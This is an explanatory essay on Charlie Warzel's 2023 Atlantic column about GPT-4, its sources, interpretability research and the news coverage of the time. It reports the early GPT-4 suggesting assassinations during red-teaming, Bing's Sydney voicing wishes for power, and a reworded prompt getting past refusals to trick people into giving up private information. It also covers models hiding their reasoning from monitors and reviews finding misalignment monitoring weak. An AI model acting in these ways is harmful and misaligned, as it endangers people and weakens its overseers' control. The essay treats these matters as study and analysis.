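# Charlie Warzel's "What Have Humans Just Unleashed?": The Atlantic's March 2023 column on GPT-4

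## What did the column say, and who were its sources?

"What Have Humans Just Unleashed?" is a column about artificial intelligence that the technology writer Charlie Warzel published in The Atlantic on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. Warzel argued that nobody, including the people building such systems, could say with confidence what the technology was or where it would lead. The line under the headline called the period tech's "optical-illusion era" and added that even the experts did not know what would come next.

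GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a program that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on huge amounts of it, and can then answer questions and write. Most people first used an LLM through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late November 2022. By March, technology companies including Microsoft and Google were racing to offer their own AI tools, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, first to people who paid for ChatGPT.

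OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, led a demonstration the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things* (Capelouto, 2023) reports that Brockman photographed a website design scribbled in a notebook, and GPT-4 turned the photo into working code. Brockman also pasted in 16 pages of the US tax code, and GPT-4 answered a complicated tax question, explained its answer, and then rewrote the explanation as a rhyming poem. The model could also describe pictures, though OpenAI had not yet opened that feature to the public. The company warned that GPT-4 still had social biases and "hallucinated", meaning it gave false answers with confidence.

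Exam results made up much of the case for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) said the model scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom tenth. Human raters who compared the two models' answers to 5,214 prompts preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of them. But the gains were uneven. Both models scored 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, and GPT-4's rating in competitive programming stayed below the fifth percentile. Warzel opened the column with the sketched website, the help with taxes and GPT-4's top score of 5 in AP Art History. The art history score is a poor example of progress because GPT-3.5 had also scored a 5.

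Warzel reported on social media for years before writing about AI. According to the author biography in Penguin Random House's *Charlie Warzel*, he was a senior technology writer at BuzzFeed News, where he covered the biggest platforms and disinformation, and then a writer-at-large for the New York Times Opinion section. At the Times he was lead writer of the Privacy Project and co-wrote a seven-part investigation of smartphone location tracking, which made him a finalist for a Livingston Award in 2020. He began contributing to The Atlantic in November 2021, and Editor & Publisher later reported that he had become a staff writer there. This background is relevant because his sharpest disagreement with anyone in the column is about social media.

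### The argument

Warzel began by admitting to both awe and fatigue. He wrote that the new models were a real feat of engineering and could feel magical, but that the constant hype was wearing people down, and no launch video could show what the world would look like once such models were part of daily life. He had spent several weeks asking researchers, academics, entrepreneurs and people building AI products about such questions, and came away disoriented. Even the near future of AI seemed to him like a mirage or an optical illusion, harder to make out the further one stood back from it. He called this state of mind "radical uncertainty", a phrase he took from one of the interviewees.

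Warzel's boldest claim was that the people making language models did not seem to know exactly what they were building, even as they rushed to build it. He noted that it is hard to trace why a model gives a particular answer, and he cited a survey in which language researchers split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could understand language. None of this had slowed the companies. Warzel's example was Microsoft, which had hurried a chatbot into its Bing search engine to get ahead of Google, only for the chatbot to turn hostile towards some users.

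Warzel also thought the "AI revolution" might well arrive in a duller form, as a set of features in office software. Millions of people with no interest in chatbots would encounter generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code) inside Slack, Gmail or Microsoft Office. He saw a new partnership between OpenAI and the consultancy Bain as a preview of this, lucrative and a little soulless. He guessed that the coming months might bring lost call-centre jobs and copyright lawsuits, among other things.

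Warzel then turned from office software to trust. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written publicly that the technology the company hoped to build might carry existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Warzel thought that nobody, including Altman, could fully explain why they should be the ones to build it.

Warzel ends with a comparison of his own. His interviewees had likened AI to the agricultural revolution, the industrial revolution, the internet and social media. None had mentioned nuclear weapons, but Warzel could not stop thinking about them. He wondered whether the unease in his conversations resembled the mood in the 1940s at Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the atomic bomb. The column's last line is "At least those people knew what they were building."

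Warzel hedged this ending heavily. He wrote that he did not think large language models were going to kill us all, and that he did not lie awake worrying about murderous machines. He could not say what advances would make them a genuine concern, and he conceded that he lacked the technical understanding to judge what later models might do. He said the nuclear comparison applied to what the true believers said they were building towards, not to any system that existed in March 2023, and he granted that ChatGPT did not really resemble the Manhattan Project. But it still bothered him that some of the technology's own champions talked about extinction. Warzel only reports the fear of extinction, but he himself claims that the builders do not know what they are building.

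He kept to that division in public. Five days after the column, he was the guest on Derek Thompson's podcast, Plain English. The topics listed in the description of the episode, *The AI Revolution Could Be Bigger and Weirder Than We Can Imagine* (2023), include why "some people" think GPT-4 will bring about the apocalypse.

### Nathan Labenz and the red team

The phrase "radical uncertainty" came from Warzel's interview with Nathan Labenz, whom he introduced as an entrepreneur building AI video technology at a company called Waymark. Labenz already used AI models for tasks such as captioning video clips, and looked forward to "a future of abundant expertise", with doctors using AI to help them reach diagnoses. But he also told Warzel, "I don't think we're ready for what we're creating," and compared AI deployed at scale to an invasive species that enters an ecosystem and changes everything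 around it.

Labenz had an unusual basis for both opinions because he had served on GPT-4's red team, the group of outsiders whom OpenAI asked to look for the model's flaws and dangers before release. He is one of 41 adversarial testers whom OpenAI thanks by name in the acknowledgements of its system card, a long document on the model's risks attached to the company's technical report. OpenAI adds there that taking part did not mean endorsing its deployment plans.

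Warzel did not mention this, and nothing on the public record explains why. On 17 March, the day after the column appeared, Welch and Schneider (2023) introduced Labenz to their podcast audience in *GPT-4* as a red teamer and the founder of a company that was an OpenAI customer. The list of names may not have been public when Warzel was writing, since the version of the system card attached to the technical report cites a web page that OpenAI consulted on 17 March.

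The missing detail makes "a future of abundant expertise" sound less like a salesman's line, because Labenz had spent the previous autumn testing whether GPT-4 could give expert advice. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, recorded about two weeks after the launch, he described replaying his own past appointments with professionals so that he could compare the model's advice with what a doctor, lawyer or mechanic had told him. One test concerned a blob of material that an eccentric dentist had once stuck to the back of his tooth. The model replied that this did not sound like standard dental practice, mentioned that dentists often harden such material with ultraviolet light (which Labenz then remembered happening), and recommended much the same removal that a second dentist had carried out. These were one enthusiast's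 informal trials, and Labenz himself warned that the model made things up.

He also had a commercial interest. Waymark had been paying OpenAI a couple of thousand dollars a month for a support programme, and its product depended on models like these. This gave him a reason to praise the technology, so his enthusiasm is somewhat weaker evidence than his alarm, which ran against his interest.

Labenz held back part of the story until November 2023, when OpenAI's board abruptly fired Altman and took him back within days. According to 80,000 Hours, whose podcast interviewed him that month, Labenz said that telling it earlier would have felt like an attack on OpenAI, however carefully he put it. His account, in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, starts in August 2022, when OpenAI emailed him access to an unnamed new model as part of a customer preview. Within hours he was using it instead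 of web search. The OpenAI staff he dealt with seemed much less sure of what they had. When they asked whether the model might be useful for knowledge work, he burst out that he would rather consult it than a human doctor. If he remembers that exchange accurately, it supports Warzel's thesis more directly than anything Labenz says in the column.

Labenz asked to join the safety review and spent two months on it, working 80 hours a week by his own count. The early version did whatever a user asked. When Labenz played a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names and reasons. A later version, which OpenAI expected to refuse dangerous requests, still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible. Labenz told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 because the good would far outweigh the harm. But he also said that the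 company did not have the model under control and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release without advances in safety. He asked whether the company had set any conditions for release, but OpenAI would not say.

Labenz then consulted friends in AI safety research, who sent him to OpenAI's board. The member he spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. This astonished Labenz, who had been using it as a customer for more than two months. A fellow red teamer told OpenAI about the conversation, and the company removed Labenz from the red team for talking to outsiders. OpenAI also told the board member that he was not to be trusted, and she then wrote back to him that she would take the matter up internally.

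Labenz came to view OpenAI much more favourably. Weeks later the company launched ChatGPT on the weaker GPT-3.5, which he took as a sign that it was trying out its safety controls on a less powerful model first. People got round these controls on the first day, but the controls still worked far better than those he had tested. By November 2023 he credited OpenAI with "an impressive balance" between spreading the technology and investing in long-term safety, and he praised its promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling much more capable AI. His remaining complaint was that a prompt he had written in 2022 to make the model trick people into giving up private information had worked on every version of GPT-4 until the newest, which refused the original wording but still complied with a subtler one.

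All of this is one participant's account of private conversations. Rob Wiblin, who hosted the 80,000 Hours interview, cautioned listeners that nearly everyone involved in the dispute over Altman's firing denied that it was about a specific disagreement over safety. Other testers also rated the red-teaming more highly than Labenz, who remembered about 30 participants, only half of them engaged, with little guidance from OpenAI. Many of the testers who spoke to the Financial Times (2023) in April called the company's safety assessment rigorous. Some, including Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, saw the model's answers become considerably safer over the testing period. Kahn had been startled by how detailed its advice on cyberattacks was. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports more than 50 outside experts and several rounds of testing. Labenz took part only in the first months, which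 may explain some of the difference. OpenAI also conceded that its testers came mostly from English-speaking Western countries, and that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation of the risks.

### The other sources

Warzel's only source from inside a company building language models was an anonymous employee of a large technology company. Warzel withheld the employee's and the company's names because the company barred the employee from discussing its products. The employee spoke of a "doomer fear" among colleagues in the field that "we still don't know a lot about how large language models work." A doomer is someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe.

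The quotation suggests that at least one insider believed this and thought others in the field did too. The employee was breaking a rule by talking, which is some reason to think the worry was sincere. We can't tell from the quotation how many colleagues shared the fear, or whether the employee trained models or sold them. The quotation is also narrower than Warzel's introduction to it, because someone can know little about how a model produces its answers and still know a fair amount about what it can do, how often it fails and who will buy it. Readers don't have to rely on the employee's word for the narrower claim, because researchers publish what they know about how these models work internally.

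Of the three people Warzel interviewed by name, only Melanie Mitchell had no commercial stake in AI. She is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who studies abstraction and analogy in people and machines, and Warzel cited a survey from her 2023 paper on the debate over understanding in language models. She took no side in the column. She told Warzel that some very prominent researchers saw the beginnings of understanding in these systems while others saw machinery for stringing words together, and that outsiders could hardly know what to think when the experts disagreed this much. Warzel also quoted her warning that a test designed for humans rests on assumptions about human thinking that may not hold for a language model, which bears directly on the exam scores OpenAI had just published. The Yale Review's *Melanie Mitchell* page lists a later essay, from June 2026, on the "dangerous unknowns"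 at the heart of LLMs.

Warzel quoted Altman only from "Planning for AGI and beyond", a post Altman published on OpenAI's website in February 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI about as capable as people across most mental work, though definitions vary. Warzel described it as a machine on a par with human thinking, while OpenAI's phrase was systems "generally smarter than humans", a more ambitious goal. Altman argued that the benefits of AGI were so great that society could not and should not stop its development forever, and that society and the developers would have to work out how to get it right. He listed misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption among the dangers. Warzel found the promised benefits and the risks equally vague. Altman had an obvious interest in concluding that development must go on, and Warzel had no chance to press him on it in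 quoting a post.

Warzel also spoke with Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, had written a book about AI with Henry Kissinger, and by 2023 was investing in AI companies. Near the end of their conversation, Schmidt offered a deliberately dystopian example in which racists write hateful messages and use AI tools to rework them so that they spread further. The company behind the tools means no harm but still multiplies the racists' power. Schmidt argued that the right people needed to put time and money into shaping the technology early. He expected it to cause all sorts of problems but also considered it a material improvement in human intelligence.

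Warzel asked whether the trade was worth it. Schmidt replied, "My answer is hell yeah." He said the world's biggest problems, such as climate change, were very hard, so he always wanted people to be smarter. He said he had picked the grim example because the people who built social media 15 years earlier had not understood what would happen with election interference and "crazy people", and he did not want the same mistakes repeated.

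Warzel was unconvinced. Social media's founders may have failed to foresee the harm, he wrote, but it was reasonably predictable, because it came from connecting the world and opening up speech at enormous scale, very fast and for profit, under a small group of people absorbed in what was technically possible. Schmidt's remedy of early attention from capable people makes sense if the problem was ignorance, but if it was haste and the profit motive, the same people could pay close attention and still repeat the harm.

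The reply conflicts somewhat with the rest of the column, in which Warzel argued for radical uncertainty. Someone who thinks the damage from the last technology was predictable might be expected to think the same of the next one. Warzel's answer was that language models were of a different order of scale and complexity from social networks. That may be right, but he gave little argument for it. Harms are also easier to call predictable after they have happened, though Warzel had spent the decade reporting on these platforms as the harms appeared.

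In May 2023, Schmidt and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that AI was about to make social media much more toxic.

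## Did the builders really not know what they were building?

OpenAI's engineers knew how they had made GPT-4. They chose its design and data, trained it to predict text, and then adjusted it using people's ratings of its answers. Outsiders knew much less because OpenAI, citing competition and safety, left the model's size, hardware, data and training method out of the technical report. This secrecy accounted for some of the ignorance Warzel encountered in March 2023.

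But his claim was about the finished model rather than how it was made. In early 2023 the engineers could explain very little about why a model gave a particular answer, though they could forecast some measures of a new model's performance remarkably well. Experts disagreed about whether such a model understands language, partly because they disagreed about what "understands" means.

### Explaining an answer

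When a conventional tax program gives a wrong figure, a programmer can look for the faulty rule, because somebody wrote it. An LLM's behavior instead comes from training, which starts with a huge set of arbitrary numbers, called weights, and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets slightly better at predicting the next word. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had 175 billion weights, and nobody decided what each one was for. An engineer with full access to the model can list every multiplication behind an answer and still not have an explanation a person would accept. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) wrote in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that even the researchers who build such systems have limited intuitions about them at this scale.

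Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Two years after the column, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) published one of the field's most detailed results, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a second network to imitate the model's internal activity using 30 million "features", many of which each respond to one recognisable concept. They could then trace which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

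The researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly supplied "Austin". It might have memorised the link between the two cities. The trace suggested that features for Dallas had activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin, and that a more direct shortcut was also active. To check this, they returned to the original model, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not lead to Sacramento.

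Another test used a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. The model had apparently picked a rhyme in advance, although its basic training consisted of predicting one word at a time. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half the poems they examined. Anthropic had not designed this behaviour, and it published the finding five months after releasing the model.

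The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and cautioned that even these captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. In April 2025, the month after the paper, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, an introduction to this research, quotes that line. Anthropic does interpretability research, so it had some reason to stress the need for it, but it also sells the models. Amodei's statement is close to what Warzel had claimed.

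The tools have since improved, but at least two leading laboratories have moved away from the goal of a complete explanation. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), and now puts more effort into catching bad behaviour as it happens and finding its cause.

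Part of the reason is that models' written reasoning, an easier source of evidence, is becoming less useful. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers therefore have more need to study what happens inside the models. One new tool, the Jacobian lens, shows which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version in *Circuits Updates*, but asked readers to treat the results like something a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

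Some researchers are much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field gave up on individual neurons too early. He and others had been able to interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an older image-recognition network. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He says that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. In a pseudonymous reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the techniques work on laboratories' own models, whose designs are secret. Even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to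 explain how a great many neurons combine to produce one answer.

Researchers can also find explanations that aren't there. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several standard interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and, through a statistical error, found "activity" that seemed to track human emotions. Experiments like the swap of Texas for California matter so much because they test whether an explanation is right. Engineers in 2026 can explain parts of some answers and test those explanations, which is far more than they could do in March 2023, though still far less than a programmer can do with a tax program.

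### Predicting a new model

Warzel's claim is weaker here, because OpenAI had made a forecast about GPT-4 and got it right. The forecast concerned the training loss, a measure of the model's average error in predicting text. OpenAI trained a series of much smaller models in the same way and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. The constants a, b and c come from the small models. Because b is negative, the loss falls as computing power grows, but never below c. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run began, tested it on some of its own code that it had kept out of the training data, and found it highly accurate.

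Loss doesn't measure whether a model can write a program or pass an exam, so OpenAI also tried to forecast a practical skill, solving the short Python programming problems in HumanEval. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, using the rule that the average of −log(pass rate) falls in proportion to C^(−k), where C is computing power. Under this rule, a jump in ability that looks startling can still follow a smooth curve. If k were 0.2, for example, a thousandfold increase in computing power would divide the average by about four. An average of 1.6, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 20%, would fall to 0.4, which corresponds to 67%.

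OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its forecasts before training ended. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. GPT-4 solved 67.0% of the whole set, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5.

Other abilities did not follow the trend. One test, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50 loses $85 on average, so the right answer is no, even if the person who took it won. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the test first shows the model examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, then asks about a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won. A model that has learned the wrong lesson from the examples judges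 the bet by its outcome. Larger models had been getting worse at this, so anyone extrapolating from them would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it reversed the trend. OpenAI conceded that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict".

Scores on multiple-choice tests are particularly hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the wrong answers. A model may steadily assign more probability to the right option as it grows, but whether it scores the point also depends on how much it assigns to each wrong option, which is harder to predict. Many of the exams in GPT-4's launch publicity had multiple-choice sections, and OpenAI published no advance forecast for any of them. This fits Labenz's recollection that OpenAI staff, who could predict the model's error on unseen code, still asked him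 whether the finished model might be useful for knowledge work.

Developers have since turned to forecasting behaviour. A footnote in *the perilous state of frontier ai* (2026) describes June 2026 work in which OpenAI tried to predict a model's behaviour before release by simulating its use with about 1.3 million conversations. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough for planning. But the method could not predict behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Something that rare could still happen up to 5,000 times a day in a service handling a billion messages daily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies relevant to its safety argument might change suddenly with scale.

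### Whether the models understand language

The survey Warzel cited predates ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports answers collected in May and June 2022 from researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds and studies language software. On one item, 51% of respondents agreed and 49% disagreed that a model that had learned from nothing but text could, with sufficient data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

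Mitchell and Krakauer give the sample as 480 people. That is how many completed the survey, but Michael and colleagues based their percentages on the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, and left out the few who took no side. The 327 were about 5% of the researchers who qualified. They were also disproportionately American, which affects the result because 61% of respondents in the United States agreed with the statement, compared with 31% of those in Europe. Men agreed more often than women (58% to 37%). A more representative sample might well have produced a majority against the statement.

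The question was also about what some text-only model could do in principle, not about any existing system. The survey's organisers told respondents to use whatever definition of "understand" they thought the field should use, so two people who expected the same performance from a model could give opposite answers. Another question was arguably more relevant to GPT-4, which accepted images as well as text. It asked about models also trained on images and other data, and 67% agreed that one of those could understand language. The survey is good evidence that the field was divided in 2022 and that its members knew it, since on average they guessed that 49% would agree with the text-only statement. It doesn't show that experts were evenly split over GPT-4.

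The sceptics, one of the two camps that Mitchell described to Warzel, had slogans such as "stochastic parrot" and "blurry JPEG". The first comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, who argued that a language model strings words together according to how they tend to combine, with no reference to meaning. The second comes from an essay that the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang published in the New Yorker in February 2023. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail, and the gaps are filled with estimates. Chiang suggested that ChatGPT does something similar with the text of the web, so that its false statements resemble the smudges in an over-compressed photograph. He granted that the best way to compress a page of sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic, but he thought the models' mistakes with large numbers showed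 that they had not done so.

The other camp pointed out that by 2022 the models were matching or beating people on some standard tests of language understanding, and that larger models kept doing better. Some researchers concluded that the models already understood language in a real if limited way, and that making them larger still might bring them to human level.

Mitchell and Krakauer doubted that the tests could settle the matter. Their best example is a benchmark that presents an argument and asks which of two statements is consistent with it. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored nearly as well as people. Researchers then noticed that the presence of certain words, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they rewrote the questions to remove these clues, BERT's score fell to about the level of random guessing. A person who does well on such a test has almost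 certainly understood the arguments, but a language model may not have, because it is far better than people at spotting faint statistical patterns across thousands of questions.

This applies to the exams in GPT-4's launch. To guard against simple memorisation, OpenAI removed questions that had appeared in the training data, rescored each exam, and reported the lower score. But that check does not rule out shortcuts in questions the model had never seen. Bar examiners also assume that someone who can answer their questions can do much else that a lawyer does, which may not be true of a model.

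Mitchell and Krakauer thought that human understanding rests on concepts, compact mental models of cause and effect that let people generalise from little data. They left open whether LLMs might form something similar, or whether enormous numbers of correlations might serve the same purpose. They suggested that the latter might fairly be called a new, nonhuman kind of understanding.

The debate was still open in 2024, when *Understanding Understanding* described most researchers as cautious and sceptical to varying degrees. Mitchell's June 2026 essay suggests that she remains wary. But the evidence has shifted. The Dallas experiment found an intermediate step of the kind that sceptics said a word predictor would lack, though only for a simple fact about geography. AI systems also now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so it is hard to argue that their abilities must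 stay shallow. People can still deny that this counts as understanding, but we can now infer much less from that about what the next model will be unable to do.

### The comparison with Los Alamos

Warzel's closing line, that the atomic scientists at least knew what they were building, is true in one important way. The physicist Robert Serber began his April 1943 lectures to new arrivals at Los Alamos by telling them that the goal was a practical military weapon that released energy through a chain reaction of fast neutrons. The scientists had a theory of how that would work, which they used to estimate roughly how much uranium they needed and to identify which measurements would improve the estimate. They trusted the simpler of their two designs, the uranium bomb, enough that it was dropped on Hiroshima without a full test beforehand.

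They were much less sure of the plutonium bomb. In 1944 they discovered that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the design they had planned, and had to reorganise the laboratory around a harder one. Before the first test, in July 1945, the physicists ran a betting pool on the size of the explosion. Norman Ramsey bet on zero. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, chose the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT, and Edward Teller chose 45,000. Isidor Rabi won with 18,000; the long-accepted figure for the actual explosion is about 21,000. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's training loss was far better than most of these guesses. But the size of the explosion was the most important fact about a bomb, while training loss is a poor guide to what people will do with a language model.

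The Los Alamos scientists also had to consider an existential risk. In 1942 Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to start a runaway fusion reaction and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this practically impossible. In a later written analysis, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller calculated that the hot air would lose more energy as radiation than fusion would produce, even on pessimistic assumptions. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and there was little experimental evidence behind it.

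Warzel's comparison is strongest here. The physicists could test their worst fear by comparing two quantities. AI developers have no such calculation. In the 2022 survey, 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but they had no accepted theory for working out whether this was true. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there was still no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

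The comparison is weaker in other respects. A bomb has one function, which its designers chose, so they understood much of what it was by knowing its purpose. An LLM has thousands of uses that its developers never listed. They can also release it to a few people, watch what happens and withdraw it, which is impossible with an explosion. Los Alamos had a sound theory but was still surprised. In 1954 one of its hydrogen bombs yielded about 15 megatons, two and a half times the expected 6, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Warzel gives the physicists somewhat too much credit in his last line, but they did have a theory they could use afterwards to work out what they had got wrong.

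### Vouching for a model in 2026

Developers now publish long arguments that their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's August 2026 report argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument in October. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public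 evidence suggested.

METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. METR had much more access for its second review, which covered the report's section on AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

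In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

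## How did the column fit the press coverage of early 2023?

A month before Warzel's column, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose had a much stranger encounter with a chatbot. On Valentine's Day 2023 he spent two hours talking to the one that Microsoft had built into Bing. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), published on 16 February, reported that the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage. A week earlier he had written that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine.

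Roose admitted that he had pushed the chatbot. He asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. In the full transcript, which the Times published, the chatbot first answered that it was just a chat mode and didn't know whether it had one. Roose asked it to try anyway and to be as unfiltered as possible, and it produced a speech about wanting to be free, powerful and alive. But he hadn't asked for its declarations of love, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he didn't know why the chatbot had made them. Scott is a better source than the anonymous employee in Warzel's column on how little the builders understood their systems, because he was a named executive talking about a specific failure, although OpenAI had made the underlying model.

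On 12 March, two days before GPT-4 came out, the Times ran a column by Ezra Klein called "This Changes Everything". Nonzero's *OK, it's time to freak out about AI* quotes Klein as saying that people could typically see 10 or 20 years ahead, but that he doubted they still could. Klein cited a survey in which about half of the AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would lose control of AI and die out or be permanently disempowered as a result. Warzel's theme of radical uncertainty had therefore appeared in a larger publication four days before his column.

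Roose (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Exciting and Scary*, followed on 15 March, the day before Warzel's column. He drew on much of the same launch material as Warzel, including the website built from a sketch and the art history exam. He also relied on an anonymous insider, a tester who said that GPT-4 had caused an "existential crisis".

On 24 March the historian Yuval Harari published an essay in the Times with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology. According to Fortune, they argued that AI threatened the "foundations of our society" if companies released it irresponsibly, and that the race to dominate the market should not determine how fast they deployed it.

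In late March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Early news reports that WNYC Studios later replayed put the number of signatories at more than 1,000. By 13 April, the number had passed 20,000, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* (2023).

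### What each writer asked readers to believe

Harari and his co-authors argued that AI endangered civilisation, and the letter's signatories wanted readers to support a policy on that basis. Roose's claim about GPT-4 was more modest. He had used it for a few hours, during which it helped with a complicated tax problem, planned a child's birthday party and coined the word "flembostriquat". *GPT-4 Is Exciting and Scary* describes the model as a marvel that left him dizzy, and suggests that people should perhaps be both excited and scared.

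The computer scientist Cal Newport thought people were making too much of ChatGPT. In *My Thoughts on ChatGPT*, he summarised an essay he had written that spring. He agreed that it was hard to predict how language models would fit into people's lives, but he was sure they were "incapable of hatching diabolical plans" and thought they were unlikely to undermine the economy. He concluded that people had unleashed something "more automaton than golem". The first commenter called this completely untrue and described a company that had just fired its four-person marketing department because of ChatGPT. Newport was judging chatbots that did little but return text, so his verdict is a poor guide to AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks and came into wide use later.

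Newport and Warzel both wrote of something "unleashed", but Newport thought he could say what it was, while Warzel argued that nobody could yet. Warzel's claim is hard to prove wrong because it predicts very little about the future, but he did have to show that the experts really were at a loss at the time. Klein held a view similar to Warzel's but finished with what Nonzero calls a pretty radical prescription, whereas Warzel finished with an unease he could not resolve.

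Not all of The Atlantic's coverage shared this mood. Matteo Wong gave a more modest account of GPT-4, and one of the magazine's newsletters that week was headlined "Don't Be Misled by GPT-4's Gift of Gab". Another headline from those days, "Welcome to the Big Blur", was closer to Warzel's image of a mirage.

### The charge that alarm sells the product

On 31 March Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, attacked this coverage in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023). Altman had recently said he was "a little bit scared" of what OpenAI was making. Merchant asked why a chief executive would keep telling the public how worried he was about his own product, and answered that it was good marketing.

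Merchant thought talk of AI's dangers helped OpenAI sell it. Members of the public would want to try something that might unravel the world, and companies, which he expected to provide most of OpenAI's income, would buy it for fear of being left behind. He based the point about companies on the work of the historian David Noble, who had found that managers' fear of missing out drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s, whether or not the machines were useful. Merchant also argued that a company that sincerely feared its product would not have put it into a search engine.

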